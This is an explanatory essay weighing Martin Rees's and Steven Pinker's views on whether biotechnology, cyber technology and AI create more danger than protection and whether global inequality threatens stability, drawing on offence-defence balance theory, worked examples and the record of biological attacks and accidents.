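# Do biotechnology, cyber technology and AI create more danger than protection, and does global inequality threaten peace?

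## What are the two claims, and who makes them?

Biotechnology, computing and artificial intelligence (AI) are dual-use technologies, meaning that their knowledge, tools or products can be used both to protect and to harm. A virologist can use the same methods to develop a vaccine or to alter a virus, and a program that finds weak points in a computer network is useful to both the network's owner and a thief. Governments have dealt with dual-use technology before, above all nuclear physics, which is used to produce both electricity and bombs. The newer technologies have reopened the debate because they cost less and far more people can obtain them.

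The first claim is that biotechnology, cyber technology and AI expose the world to dangers that could outweigh their benefits. The second is that wide gaps in welfare between regions make it harder to keep the world stable. Martin Rees, a British astronomer and member of the House of Lords who was Astronomer Royal for many years, has made both claims, often in the same lecture. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026). Many others support the first claim. Bill Gates, for example, warned in October 2026 that criminals using advanced AI without safeguards could cause major cyber disruption within a year, and he also raised the risk of AI-enabled biological attacks, according to IBTimes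 UK's *Bill Gates Warns Really 'Bad People' Will Exploit AI* (2026).

### The argument about technology

In *On the Future*, an address in the House of Lords, Rees (2019) argued that societies now depend on power grids, air traffic control, international finance, just-in-time delivery and manufacturing spread across several continents. Unless these networks are highly resilient, he argued, the harm from rare breakdowns that cascade across the world could outweigh their benefits. He used the 2008 financial crisis as his model for such a breakdown. Cities would stop without electricity, supermarket shelves would empty within days if supply chains failed, and air travel can spread a pandemic worldwide just as quickly. Vulnerability, in this sense, is a society's exposure to serious harm from an attack, accident or breakdown, and it can grow even while people become richer and healthier.

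Rees's main example is pandemics. The Black Death halved the population of some fourteenth-century English villages, and the villages carried on. Rees thinks a modern society would face serious unrest as soon as the sick overwhelmed its hospitals, which would happen before even one per cent of people had died. COVID-19 partly tested this idea. It overwhelmed hospitals in several countries without a general breakdown of order, so Rees probably set the threshold too low. In his preface to Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), *The Era of Global Risk*, he grants that people would have coped far less well with the shutdowns without mobile phones and the internet. The same networks that carry a shock can help people withstand it. The argument therefore depends on how resilient those networks are, which Rees leaves open with his "unless".

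Rees next argues that nobody can build an atomic bomb without large special-purpose facilities, whereas biotechnology uses small dual-use equipment and some amateurs practise it as a hobby. In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, a lecture at Harvard, Rees (2014) said that millions of people will one day be able to misuse biotechnology, just as they can already misuse computers. He repeated the point in 2026, telling Physics Today that one can detect someone building a nuclear weapon but that a lone person in a laboratory can create a pathogen. Small equipment does not make the work easy, and Rees says little in the lectures about the skill it demands. The contrast also fits AI less well, because developers train the largest systems in enormous data centres, though using a finished system requires only a computer and a connection.

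Rees (2020), in *Existential Risk*, lists AI with biology and computing among the technologies that could let a small group do harm on a global scale, through "error or terror". His standard example is a set of 2012 experiments in Wisconsin and the Netherlands, which showed that it was surprisingly easy to make an influenza virus more virulent and more transmissible. In 2014 the US government stopped funding such "gain of function" work. The worry was partly that the results would help terrorists and partly that a virus might escape from a laboratory with poor containment.

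In the Harvard lecture, Rees conceded that extremist groups with definite political aims were unlikely to release a pathogen, because nobody can calculate the results. He instead fears a fanatic who believes the planet has a few billion people too many. Computer attacks suit a wider range of motives, and Rees has said that a single attacker could seriously disrupt electric power grids.

In *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, a lecture at the University of Bath, Rees recalled how biologists met at Asilomar, California, in the early days of genetic engineering and agreed which experiments they should and shouldn't do. The field is now far more international and more open to commercial pressure, and he expects worldwide rules on biotechnology to be no easier to enforce than those against narcotics or tax evasion: "Whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere." The comparison is weaker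 than he suggests, because tax laws still collect most of the tax despite evasion, and a safety rule that most laboratories obey still reduces the number of dangerous experiments. Imperfect enforcement defeats the purpose only if a single breach is enough to cause disaster. Rees fears that it is, and so he expects governments to face a worsening conflict between security, privacy and freedom.

Some accounts make Rees's forecast darker than it is. The newspaper The National, which interviewed him in 2020, said he put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at around 50 per cent. But in the Harvard lecture, Rees said he had not thought humanity would wipe itself out, only that it would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks. He is also less worried about AI than many who share his general outlook. The podcast Keen On America summarised him as "very skeptical" of scenarios in which AI takes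 over. At a Cambridge dinner in March 2026 he named engineered pandemics as his greatest fear, and Better Futures Programme's *Existential Risks (and Hopes)* (2026) records his view that a society too dependent on global systems may be a more immediate danger than a rogue superintelligence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni ranks the risks similarly. He told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that he worries more about a virus escaping a laboratory than an AI escaping one.

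### The optimists' reply

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has put the opposing case most fully. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book, he treats knowledge as humanity's chief protection. Plagues, bad weather and invaders destroyed earlier civilisations that lacked the medicine, farming or arms to resist them. Institutions have also dealt with global dangers before, by curbing nuclear tests in the atmosphere, acting on the ozone hole and cutting nuclear arsenals by 85 per cent. Pinker argues that few people want to commit mass murder, and fewer still could manage it. He also argues that alarm can do harm, since fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist drove the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons served to justify the invasion of 2003. He does not promise that all will be well. *Enlightenment Wars* describes progress as solving problems, with solutions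 that create new problems for people to solve.

Pinker (2018), in *Enlightenment now*, breaks the danger from attackers into a chain of four fractions, which are the share of people who want mass murder, the share of those who can make an effective weapon, the share of their schemes that succeed, and the share of successes that end a civilisation rather than cause a disaster it survives. In an invented example, one in a million of the world's eight billion people wants mass murder, which makes 8,000 people. If one in a thousand of them is competent, eight remain. If one attempt in ten succeeds, and one success in a hundred ends a civilisation, the expected number of such catastrophes is 0.008. If better tools then raise the competent share to one in ten, the expected number rises to 0.8, even though the number of people who want mass murder hasn't changed.

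Much of the disagreement is about that second fraction. Rees can accept that would-be mass murderers are rare and still expect technology to make more of them competent. Pinker expects knowledge and institutions to hold the later fractions down. The chain leaves out accidents, since a careless researcher can kill people without meaning to. In an Undark interview, *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, Rees agreed with Pinker that for most people this is a better time to be alive than any earlier era. But he disagreed with Pinker about a new class of threats, which he described as improbable but immensely disruptive. He said people are complacent about these threats because they have not happened yet. The two men have also made a public bet on the matter.

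### The argument about inequality

In his second argument, Rees told the Lords that earlier generations were fatalistic about poverty, but people in poor countries now know through the internet what they are missing, and migration is easier. The "Asian Tigers", including South Korea and Taiwan, grew by offering cheap skilled labour, but Rees expects robots and the return of factories to rich countries to deny that route to countries that are still poor. Population growth adds to the strain. If African families remain large, the continent could have four billion people by 2100, double its number in 2050. He foresees disaffection, instability and migration on many times the scale of the Mediterranean boat crossings. He therefore argues that wealthy nations, especially in Europe, should promote prosperity in Africa, "and not just for altruistic reasons". *The Twenty-First Century*, an essay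 he wrote during the pandemic, repeats the argument almost word for word.

Some of these premises are more secure than others. Cheap phones do show people how others live, but Rees does not examine whether this makes them angry, ambitious or keen to move. He forecasts that the factory route will close but offers no data. The instability he describes is mainly migration and discontent. He does not say that the people who release viruses will come from poor countries, and the fanatic in his first argument could live anywhere. In his 2023 preface, he adds that pandemics and climate change worsen inequality within and between nations. If poor regions turn out to be less stable, their poverty may therefore be partly a result of the instability.

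Between-country inequality means differences between countries in average income, health or life chances, rather than differences among people within one country. Whether it is growing or shrinking depends on the measure. Life expectancy at birth in the early 2020s was a little above 60 years in sub-Saharan Africa and about 80 in high-income countries, according to United Nations estimates. That gap has fallen from about 25 years in 2000 to below 20. Average income per person, adjusted for local prices, is more than ten times as high in high-income countries as in sub-Saharan Africa, according to World Bank figures. That ratio has changed little since 2000, while the gap in dollars has widened. The trend is better across the world as a whole, because growth in China and India has brought a very large number of people closer to the average income of rich countries.

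Rees's particular concern with Africa therefore fits the income figures better than the health figures. His remedy also faces a difficulty. If discontent comes from seeing what others have, narrowing the gap slowly may not reduce that discontent, because more people will be able to see the gap and afford to travel.

### Four questions to keep apart

The two arguments bundle together questions that could have different answers:

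- Does a technology raise expected harm, the average once each outcome has its probability as a weight?
- Does it make the worst case worse?
- Does inequality between countries cause attacks?
- Does inequality stop countries from cooperating against dangers they share?

Insurance is ordinarily based on expected harm. Rees used the same reasoning in 2014 to argue that protection against asteroids is worth a billion dollars a year, multiplying the probability of an impact by its consequences. But a technology can reduce the average harm while making the worst case worse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a laboratory method saves 100,000 lives a year through better vaccines but adds a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that an escaped virus kills 100 million people. Escapes would kill 10,000 people a year on average, so the method would still save 90,000 lives. If the chance were one in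 500, the average loss would be 200,000 lives a year, twice what the vaccines save. Tail risk is the risk from rare events so large that they can dominate the average harm.

That sum depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Pinker objects that a stated chance of one in a hundred or one in 100,000 only reflects the assessor's confidence, and that past wars and cyberattacks include too few extreme cases to settle the matter. Rees replies that because the threats are new, a short record without catastrophe is poor evidence of safety, and that "the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable". Both are right about the lack of data, but they disagree about what to do without it. Rees gives extra weight to the worst case. He said he would not have accepted a one-in-six chance of nuclear war during the Cold War, even if the alternative had been certain Soviet dominance of Western Europe.

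Whether inequality makes attacks more likely depends on whether poverty or resentment leads people to violence, and whether those people have the skill to use these technologies. Cooperation can fail even without resentment. Rees gives the example of a poultry farmer in Vietnam, whose speed in reporting a strange sickness may determine whether a pandemic spreads across the world. A farmer without access to a vet or laboratory will report late even if he doesn't resent Europe.

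## How can one tell whether a technology favours attack or defence?

Rees and Pinker disagree about whether technology will help attackers more than defenders. Scholars of international relations have studied a similar question since the 1970s. They use the term "offence-defence balance" to compare what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. They were thinking of armies and missiles, but other researchers later applied the idea to computer networks and AI.

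### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis asked why states that only want to be safe still get into arms races and wars. He started from the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm in turn. One of his examples is a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. A line to Seistan, a district there, would give Britain a defensive advantage if only Britain built one, and Russia an offensive advantage if only Russia did. If both built, Britain would have paid heavily and gained nothing. The memorandum still favoured building, and did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

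The dilemma gets worse when governments don't notice it. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that only countries planning an attack had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Jervis pointed out that a government that is sure its weapons are obviously defensive will take a rival's alarm as proof of hostility and arm further. He also warned against the opposite mistake. Partly because of their beliefs about the causes of the First World War, British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom they could reassure.

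Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on the offence-defence balance and on whether others can tell a defensive capability from an offensive one.

The balance between attack and defence affects arms races because it determines how much each side must spend to answer the other. Suppose one country buys 100 units of arms and its rival can restore its own safety by buying 50. The first country then needs only 25 more to answer that, and the race stops after about 200 units. If the rival instead needs 120 units to offset the original 100, the first country will need 144 in reply, and the purchases will keep growing. In a crisis, if existing forces do better by striking first than by waiting, each government has a reason to attack merely because it fears that the other will.

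Jervis illustrated distinguishability with nuclear missiles. A missile on land can destroy the other side's missiles on land, so each side has to worry about how many the other builds. Missiles on submarines cannot destroy other submarines, and either side can add more without forcing a reply. Few weapons are so easy to classify. In 1932 Germany claimed that even French border forts were offensive, since forts can free an army to attack elsewhere. Jervis combined the two conditions to get four possible worlds:

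| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones** | The most dangerous world. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma is milder. States of similar size can be safe with similar forces. |
| **Others can tell them apart** | Aggression may succeed, but peaceful states need not alarm each other, and they get a warning when someone buys offensive arms. | The safest world. States can protect themselves without threatening anyone. |

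He thought that defence had the advantage for most of history, but that states could not easily tell whether others' arms were meant for attack or defence. Fortifications are hard to attack, but the armies behind them can also march out. Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous world, though only because its leaders misjudged their own weapons. They believed that attack had a large advantage, when the available technology would have allowed France and Germany to make themselves almost impregnable. That belief was enough to produce arms races and a rush to mobilise. Anyone assessing a technology therefore has to consider what governments believe about it as well as what it can do.

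The same problem has appeared with computers. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Rebecca Slayton (2017) observes that many policymakers assume cyberspace favours attack, and that many of them use this assumption to argue for giving priority to offensive operations. Attack and defence are very hard to tell apart in cyberspace. A government may break into a rival's network only to learn what the rival is planning, but it uses the same technique it would use to prepare an attack, so the rival cannot tell which it intends.

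Scholars dispute how well Jervis's theory explains actual wars. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) ranked Jervis's article among the most influential on international relations in 25 years, then examined its argument against the historical record. In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, Valeriano (2017) wrote of an "empirical rejection" of the framework, citing a 2005 assessment by Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney. Such tests are difficult because researchers must first decide whether technology favoured attack or defence in, say, 1750, and can easily infer the answer from who won.

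This dispute is about whether the balance between attack and defence causes war. Even someone who doubts that it does can use the balance to judge how hard an attack is. That use is more helpful for Rees's worries, because a government can try to reassure the states Jervis wrote about, which would settle for being left alone, but it cannot reassure a fanatic who wants fewer people on the planet.

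### The balance as a ratio of costs

Critics complained that supporters of offence-defence theory had not agreed on what the offence-defence balance was and could not measure it. In response, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent £1 billion and an attacker would need £3 billion to break through, the ratio is three. A technology favours defence if it raises the ratio and attack if it lowers it. They assume that both sides use their forces as well as they can, so that poor generalship does not affect the ratio.

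The calculation is manageable for territory because everyone can see whether the attacker took it. Success in a cyberattack is much harder to define. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a review from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that people use "balance" to mean the money each side spends, the damage attacks do, the power to coerce another country, and even the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. A technology could move these in different directions. For example, cheap hacking tools might give a small country a new way to threaten a large one without causing much damage.

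The cost figures are poor as well. In earlier work, Lohn and colleagues at the RAND Corporation showed that estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation vary by a factor of a million. Comparing total spending avoids this problem but doesn't show which side has the advantage. Defenders spend more than attackers, which some people take to mean that attack has the advantage, but defenders may simply be numerous and have a lot to protect. Householders, for example, spend far more on locks than burglars spend on crowbars, and most houses still aren't burgled.

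### Skill and organisation

A more serious objection is that technology seldom decides outcomes by itself. Keir Lieber's *War and the Engineers* (2005) examined railways, the nineteenth-century revolution in guns and artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons, and found that greater mobility did not reliably help attackers and greater firepower did not reliably help defenders. Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its weapons matters more than the weapons themselves. In his account, troops can survive modern firepower if they spread out, use cover, coordinate movement with covering fire and keep reserves in depth, but otherwise suffer heavy losses.

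In one of Biddle's cases, a German offensive in March 1918 broke through British lines after years of stalemate on the Western Front, although the Germans had hardly any tanks. In another, the British attacked in Normandy in July 1944 with hundreds of tanks and heavy bombers, and a deep German defence stopped them. Someone who knew only what equipment each side had would have predicted both results wrongly.

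Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this difficulty by assuming that both sides are competent, so their ratio describes an ideal contest. A hospital with two overworked technicians does not defend itself as well as the technology allows. If most of the world's defenders are like that hospital, the ratio is a poor guide to how much harm attackers will do.

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), the article on which her policy brief draws, Slayton defines the balance by comparing the value of an attack minus its cost with the value of defence minus its cost. Both costs depend mainly on an organisation's skill in managing complicated technology. She concludes that a balance exists only for a particular operation between particular opponents, not for cyberspace as a whole.

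Slayton tested the idea on Stuxnet, a malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges and that researchers discovered in 2010. She attributes it to the United States and Israel, and judges that it probably cost them far more than it cost Iran and delayed the Iranian programme by less than three months. Most of the attackers' money went on intelligence. To damage a centrifuge without being noticed, they had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure inside it. People who run industrial machinery often pass on such knowledge by word of mouth, so spies on the ground had to collect it, which is slow and risky. By contrast, breaking into an office network and copying files requires almost no knowledge of the physical world, and attackers routinely do it cheaply.

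A simple cost ratio would give defence the advantage in the case of Stuxnet, yet the attack went ahead. Slayton estimates that the perceived benefits to each side were about a hundred times the costs, because Iran's nuclear programme was at stake. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack costs £10 million, stopping it costs £2 million, and success is worth £1 billion to the attacker. Even if the attack has only a one in ten chance of working, its expected value is £100 million, so a rational attacker will spend the £10 million. High costs are much less likely to deter a determined state than someone seeking a small gain, and Slayton warns against complacency about power stations and factories for this reason.

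Valeriano, who reviewed the article, accepted that serious cyberattacks are difficult and expensive but objected to resting the argument on Stuxnet, which he thinks was probably an outlier. The operation was enormous, and its target was a hardened site cut off from outside networks, which made security rather cheap. He also suggests that states may escalate because the stakes are high, whichever side technology favours. Slayton's comparison can still refute the claim that attack always has the advantage in cyberspace, but one case cannot show how often defence has it. Most targets also cannot be isolated as Iran's plant was, since a hospital or a bank needs outside connections to do its work.

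### What happens when both sides invest more

The balance can also shift when attacker and defender increase their investment in step. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied this with a contest success function, a formula that relates the expected outcome of an attack to each side's investment. In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through software flaws, extra investment on both sides favours attack while investment is low and defence once it is high.

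A software flaw is a defect in a program that an attacker could use to gain access or cause damage. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently, each finding any given flaw with probability *a*. The attacker can exploit a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *a*). The expected number of usable flaws is therefore 100*a*(1 − *a*).

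When *a* is 0.001, neither side finds many flaws, and the attacker has 0.1 usable flaws on average. At 0.5 the attacker has 25, because each side finds half the flaws and the halves only partly overlap. At 0.999 the attacker has 0.1 again, because both sides find nearly all the flaws. The two sides are equally skilled in all three cases, and the ratio of their spending would be one in each.

This calculation assumes that once the defender finds a flaw, it is fixed on every machine. In practice the defender issues a patch, a software change that removes the flaw only from machines on which it is installed, and owners often install patches late or never. If patches reach 60 per cent of machines, the chance that a given machine is protected against a given flaw is 0.6*a*, and the expected number of usable flaws on an average machine becomes 100*a*(1 − 0.6*a*).

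| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if patches reach every machine | Usable flaws per average machine if patches reach 60% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 41 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 40 |

With incomplete patching, the benefit to defence almost disappears. The average number of usable flaws per machine peaks at about 42 and then hardly falls, however good both sides become at searching. If patches reached 95 per cent of machines, it would eventually fall to about five. The number also differs greatly between owners. If the same 40 per cent of machines miss every patch, each of them has nearly 100 usable flaws, while the others have almost none. At this stage, a defender gains much more from installing known fixes than from finding more flaws.

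The example leaves out several things that could change the result. If both sides use the same search tool, they will tend to find the same flaws, so fewer will be known only to the attacker. An attacker who finds a flaw a month before the defender has a month to use it. Programmers also keep adding code. Slayton describes the contest as a race to find randomly scattered flaws whose number grows with the size of the system, and in a very large system the defender is unlikely to find them all in time. An organisation that ran 50 such programs, each with an expected 0.1 usable flaws, would expect to have about five in total.

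Even so, the model explains why sensible people can disagree about whether a tool that makes searching easier for everyone will help attackers or defenders. They have different systems in mind, and each may be right about their own. The tool may help attackers if the system is neglected and neither side has looked very hard, but defenders if it is well kept and updates automatically.

The pattern also occurs outside software. A country with too few troops to cover its frontier leaves gaps for an invader. Once it has enough to cover the whole frontier, further reinforcements on both sides help the invader less. Garfinkel and Dafoe caution that other weapons may scale differently. Cheap drones that fly in swarms could come to favour either side.

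### What an assessment has to cover

Lohn collected scholars' arguments about cyber conflict and found nine for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one. The arguments for defence include that defenders design the network on which the fight takes place, can monitor it, can add resources locally and can build systems that keep working after a break-in. Attacks also take time, which gives defenders a chance to notice them. Defenders outnumber attackers and act within the law. Attackers have to get through every layer of protection and risk provoking escalation.

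Attackers choose the victim, the moment and the goal, and they need to succeed only once. They can find victims easily and exploit weaknesses that run through whole systems. Defenders have to keep their systems running reliably and usually have more bureaucracy to get through.

An attacker must get through every layer of defence in a single attempt, but only one attempt has to succeed. Suppose a network has five layers of protection and each stops half the attacks that reach it. A single attempt then has a one in 32 chance (about 3 per cent) of getting through. If an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96 per cent. A technology that makes attempts easy to repeat can therefore undo a defence that stops most of them. Counting nine arguments on each side does not show whether attack or defence has the advantage, since one argument may outweigh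 the rest in a given case.

Whether attack or defence has the advantage depends as much on who is attacking and who is defending as on the arguments about the technology. Lohn lists governments, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders as attackers, and they differ greatly in money and skill. An insider with a grudge may need little technical ability because he already has a password. Targets differ just as much, since major banks can pay skilled people to watch their networks day and night and small firms can't. A small firm also relies on the company that wrote its software, which may be on another continent, to find flaws and issue patches.

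Lohn concludes that a single verdict on whether attack or defence has the advantage is impossible, and perhaps undesirable. He thinks it more useful to ask how a new technology will shift the existing balance. That question is also easier to answer, because one can judge that a tool will speed up the search for flaws without settling the decades-old argument about whether cyberspace favours attackers.

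Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, take a wider view. They treat society as a whole as the party that gains or suffers, where Jervis and Slayton compare two opponents. When a developer releases an AI system, the effects spread to people who were never part of any contest. Corsi and colleagues group the things that determine those effects under six headings:

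- **Raw capability** is what the system can do before anyone adds safeguards, both the range of its tasks and how well it performs them.
- **Accessibility and control** cover who can use the system, at what price, and how much they can do with it.
- **Adaptability** is how easily people can modify the system for new purposes, for instance by training it further.
- **Release and spread** depend on whether the developer publishes the system or admits users gradually, and on whether it runs on ordinary devices.
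- **Safeguards** are the measures that restrict harmful use.
- **Social and technical context** includes regulation and international tension.

Most of these can help both attackers and defenders. An AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins can help to find a treatment or to design a harmful agent. Free access lets both a poor hospital and a criminal use a tool, and a system that people can easily modify can help them respond to a new threat or create one. Corsi and colleagues nevertheless expect attackers to have a natural advantage in many cases, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. They support this with examples, such as fake videos, but do not measure it. Their six headings work as a checklist, but they do not say how much weight to give each one.

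Several of the headings could also apply to biotechnology, where it matters who can obtain a method, how much skill they need to adapt it, and what checks a supplier makes before selling materials. The comparison with software doesn't hold for patching, because a health service can't protect a population overnight by sending out a file.

### From a cost ratio to a fuller test

Even a perfect measurement of the offence-defence balance would not show whether a technology makes the world more dangerous. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) presents a formal model, extending earlier work by Fearon, in which the balance is one of several quantities that affect how states fare. Another is how much states value the present over the future. Rees's argument concerns private individuals and accidents as well as states, so assessing it requires still more information.

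The cost of an attack does not show how much harm it does. A method of theft and a method of spreading a deadly disease could have the same cost ratio. Nor does cost show how many people are willing to try, which is the first step in Pinker's chain of fractions. Comparing attack with defence also leaves out accidents, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory. The harm depends on the speed of recovery too, since a power cut that lasts an hour does little damage compared with one that lasts a month. Most uses of these technologies have nothing to do with security, so any judgement about whether the dangers outweigh the benefits has to count medicines, harvests and everyday convenience.

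An invented example shows how these factors can reverse the conclusion drawn from the ratio. Before a new technology arrives, ten people a year are willing and able to attack a country's businesses. Each has a one in ten chance of success, and a successful attack does £1 million of damage, so the expected loss is £1 million a year. The technology then halves an attacker's chance of success but makes the tools so easy to use that 100 people a year can try. The balance has moved towards defence, but the expected loss has risen to £5 million a year. If businesses also learn to recover faster and halve the damage from each attack, the loss falls to £2.5 million. If the technology brings £20 million a year in other benefits, the country is clearly better off.

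If one successful attack in a thousand spreads out of control and costs £10 billion, then five successful attacks a year add £50 million to the average annual loss, more than all the benefits. In about 199 years out of 200, no attack would spread like this, so anyone judging by experience would conclude that the technology did more good than harm.

The fuller test therefore compares the world with the technology to the world without it, on two measures. The first is expected harm, including harm from accidents, weighed against the benefits. The second is how bad the worst plausible outcome is and how likely a society is to suffer a loss from which it could not recover. The world without the technology differs from the present because, if one country gives the technology up, others may develop it anyway, and that country may then face the attacks without the defences. An assessor has to judge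 what would have happened instead, and careful people can disagree about that as much as about the technology itself.

The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions, as they did for the laboratory method that saved lives on average but might release a virus. More data on costs would not resolve such a case, because the person deciding must still judge how much extra weight, if any, to give a very large loss.

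## Does the record so far show that defence keeps up?

Models of attack and defence need figures that nobody has, so optimists turn to history, where medicine is their best case. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), a joint essay, Rees put the gain in average life expectancy at seven years over the previous 25. Infectious diseases killed about 800 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900 and fewer than 40 in 1980, according to national death records. Vaccination also wiped out smallpox, which had killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century.

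Progress has sometimes reversed. The influenza pandemic of 1918 appears in the American figures as a sharp spike, and AIDS pushed the death rate up again after 1980. According to the World Health Organization (WHO), COVID-19 cut average life expectancy worldwide by nearly two years between 2019 and 2021, cancelling about a decade of gains, though most countries have since recovered them. Nearly all the deaths in these figures had natural causes. The figures therefore show that medicine has done well against natural diseases, but not that it would do as well against a disease someone chose because doctors had no defence against it.

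### Tabarrok's argument from stability

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that new technology has rarely shifted the balance between attack and defence. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the world. He thinks anyone told in the 1970s that terrorists would one day carry more computing power than IBM had ever produced would have predicted a collapse in computer security. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war, as a share of world population, swung widely between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to airstrikes.

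Tabarrok tentatively suggests that the balance between attack and defence is stable because attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land he takes, and a hacker must protect his own computers, so a technology that makes breaking in easier also harms the people who use it. This argument fits governments and criminal gangs, but not the fanatic Rees fears, who has nothing to defend and may not mind catching the disease he spreads.

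*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* instead explains the stability by adaptation. If cheap drones make it easier to kill a president, bodyguards will buy any countermeasure that costs less than losing the president would. A new weapon then leads to more spending on protection rather than more deaths. If so, steady death rates don't show that the balance stayed the same, because the balance compares the costs of attack and defence. Tabarrok himself reports that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, a nearly fivefold rise in total. He thinks this roughly matches the growth of the online economy.

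His other measures are also indirect. Reading a genome is a different skill from making a dangerous virus, so the price of sequencing is weak evidence of how many people could mount an attack. War deaths depend on politics as well as weapons. A reader quoted in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* points out that the English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the population of what is now the UK but hardly affected the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. A flat average could therefore hide a shift from scattered local disasters to simultaneous ones, which are harder to recover from because fewer neighbours can help.

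Tabarrok makes a good case against assuming that more powerful technology must bring more destruction. He allows that some threshold may lie ahead but says that people who expect one need to provide evidence.

### Biological attacks and accidents

Few biological attacks are on record, and most of the discussion is about three of them. The table also includes the worst accident that a government has admitted at a biological weapons site.

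| Event | Known casualties from disease | Why the harm stayed limited |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax leak from a Soviet military site, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | At least 66 deaths | Anthrax does not normally spread between people, and the wind blew it away from most of the city. |
| Food poisoning by followers of the guru Rajneesh, Oregon, 1984 | 751 ill, no deaths | The group wanted to keep voters at home during a local election, and chose a bacterium that seldom kills. |
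| Attempts by the Aum Shinrikyo cult, Japan, 1990–95 | None known | Members failed to produce an effective biological weapon. |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 22 ill, of whom 5 died | The letters reached few people, and doctors treated many others with antibiotics as a precaution. |

Aum Shinrikyo is the best evidence that biological attacks are hard. It had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale, yet its biological attempts failed. It then used the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, to kill at least 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The anthrax letters are less reassuring, because the skill behind them may have come from a defensive programme. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial.

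Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues, much as Pinker does, that biological attacks are rare because few people want to commit them and those who do seldom have the expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will supply what they lack.

None of the four cases involved a disease that spreads easily from person to person, so they offer little guidance on the attack Rees worries about most, in which a single release could infect people on every continent. They also leave out wartime attacks, such as the Japanese army's spreading of plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. Historians' estimates of the deaths from those attacks vary widely, up to several hundred thousand.

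Accidents have involved contagious diseases. In 1978 smallpox infected and killed a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. Rees and Pinker mention a 2007 leak from the Pirbright site in Surrey that caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among livestock. A much larger case may have occurred in 1977, when a strain of influenza that had vanished in the 1950s came back almost unchanged. Many virologists suspect a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident, and a common estimate puts the deaths at about 700,000. If they are right, human error caused a very large biological disaster before modern biotechnology existed.

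The public record may be incomplete, too. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's role only in 1992.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Rees first wrote about these hazards in 2002, and he predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one event, within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment but exclude deaths that the disease caused only indirectly.

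Rees expected that by 2020 thousands of people, perhaps millions, would be able to cause a biological disaster. He worried about both organised terrorists and loners with the mentality of people who write computer viruses, and he doubted that governments could enforce safety rules worldwide. Pinker replied that people overestimate the risk of any disaster they can picture, and that pessimists get credit for being serious while optimists seem complacent. He argued that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely to happen. He added that few people want senseless destruction and that complicated plots tend to go wrong.

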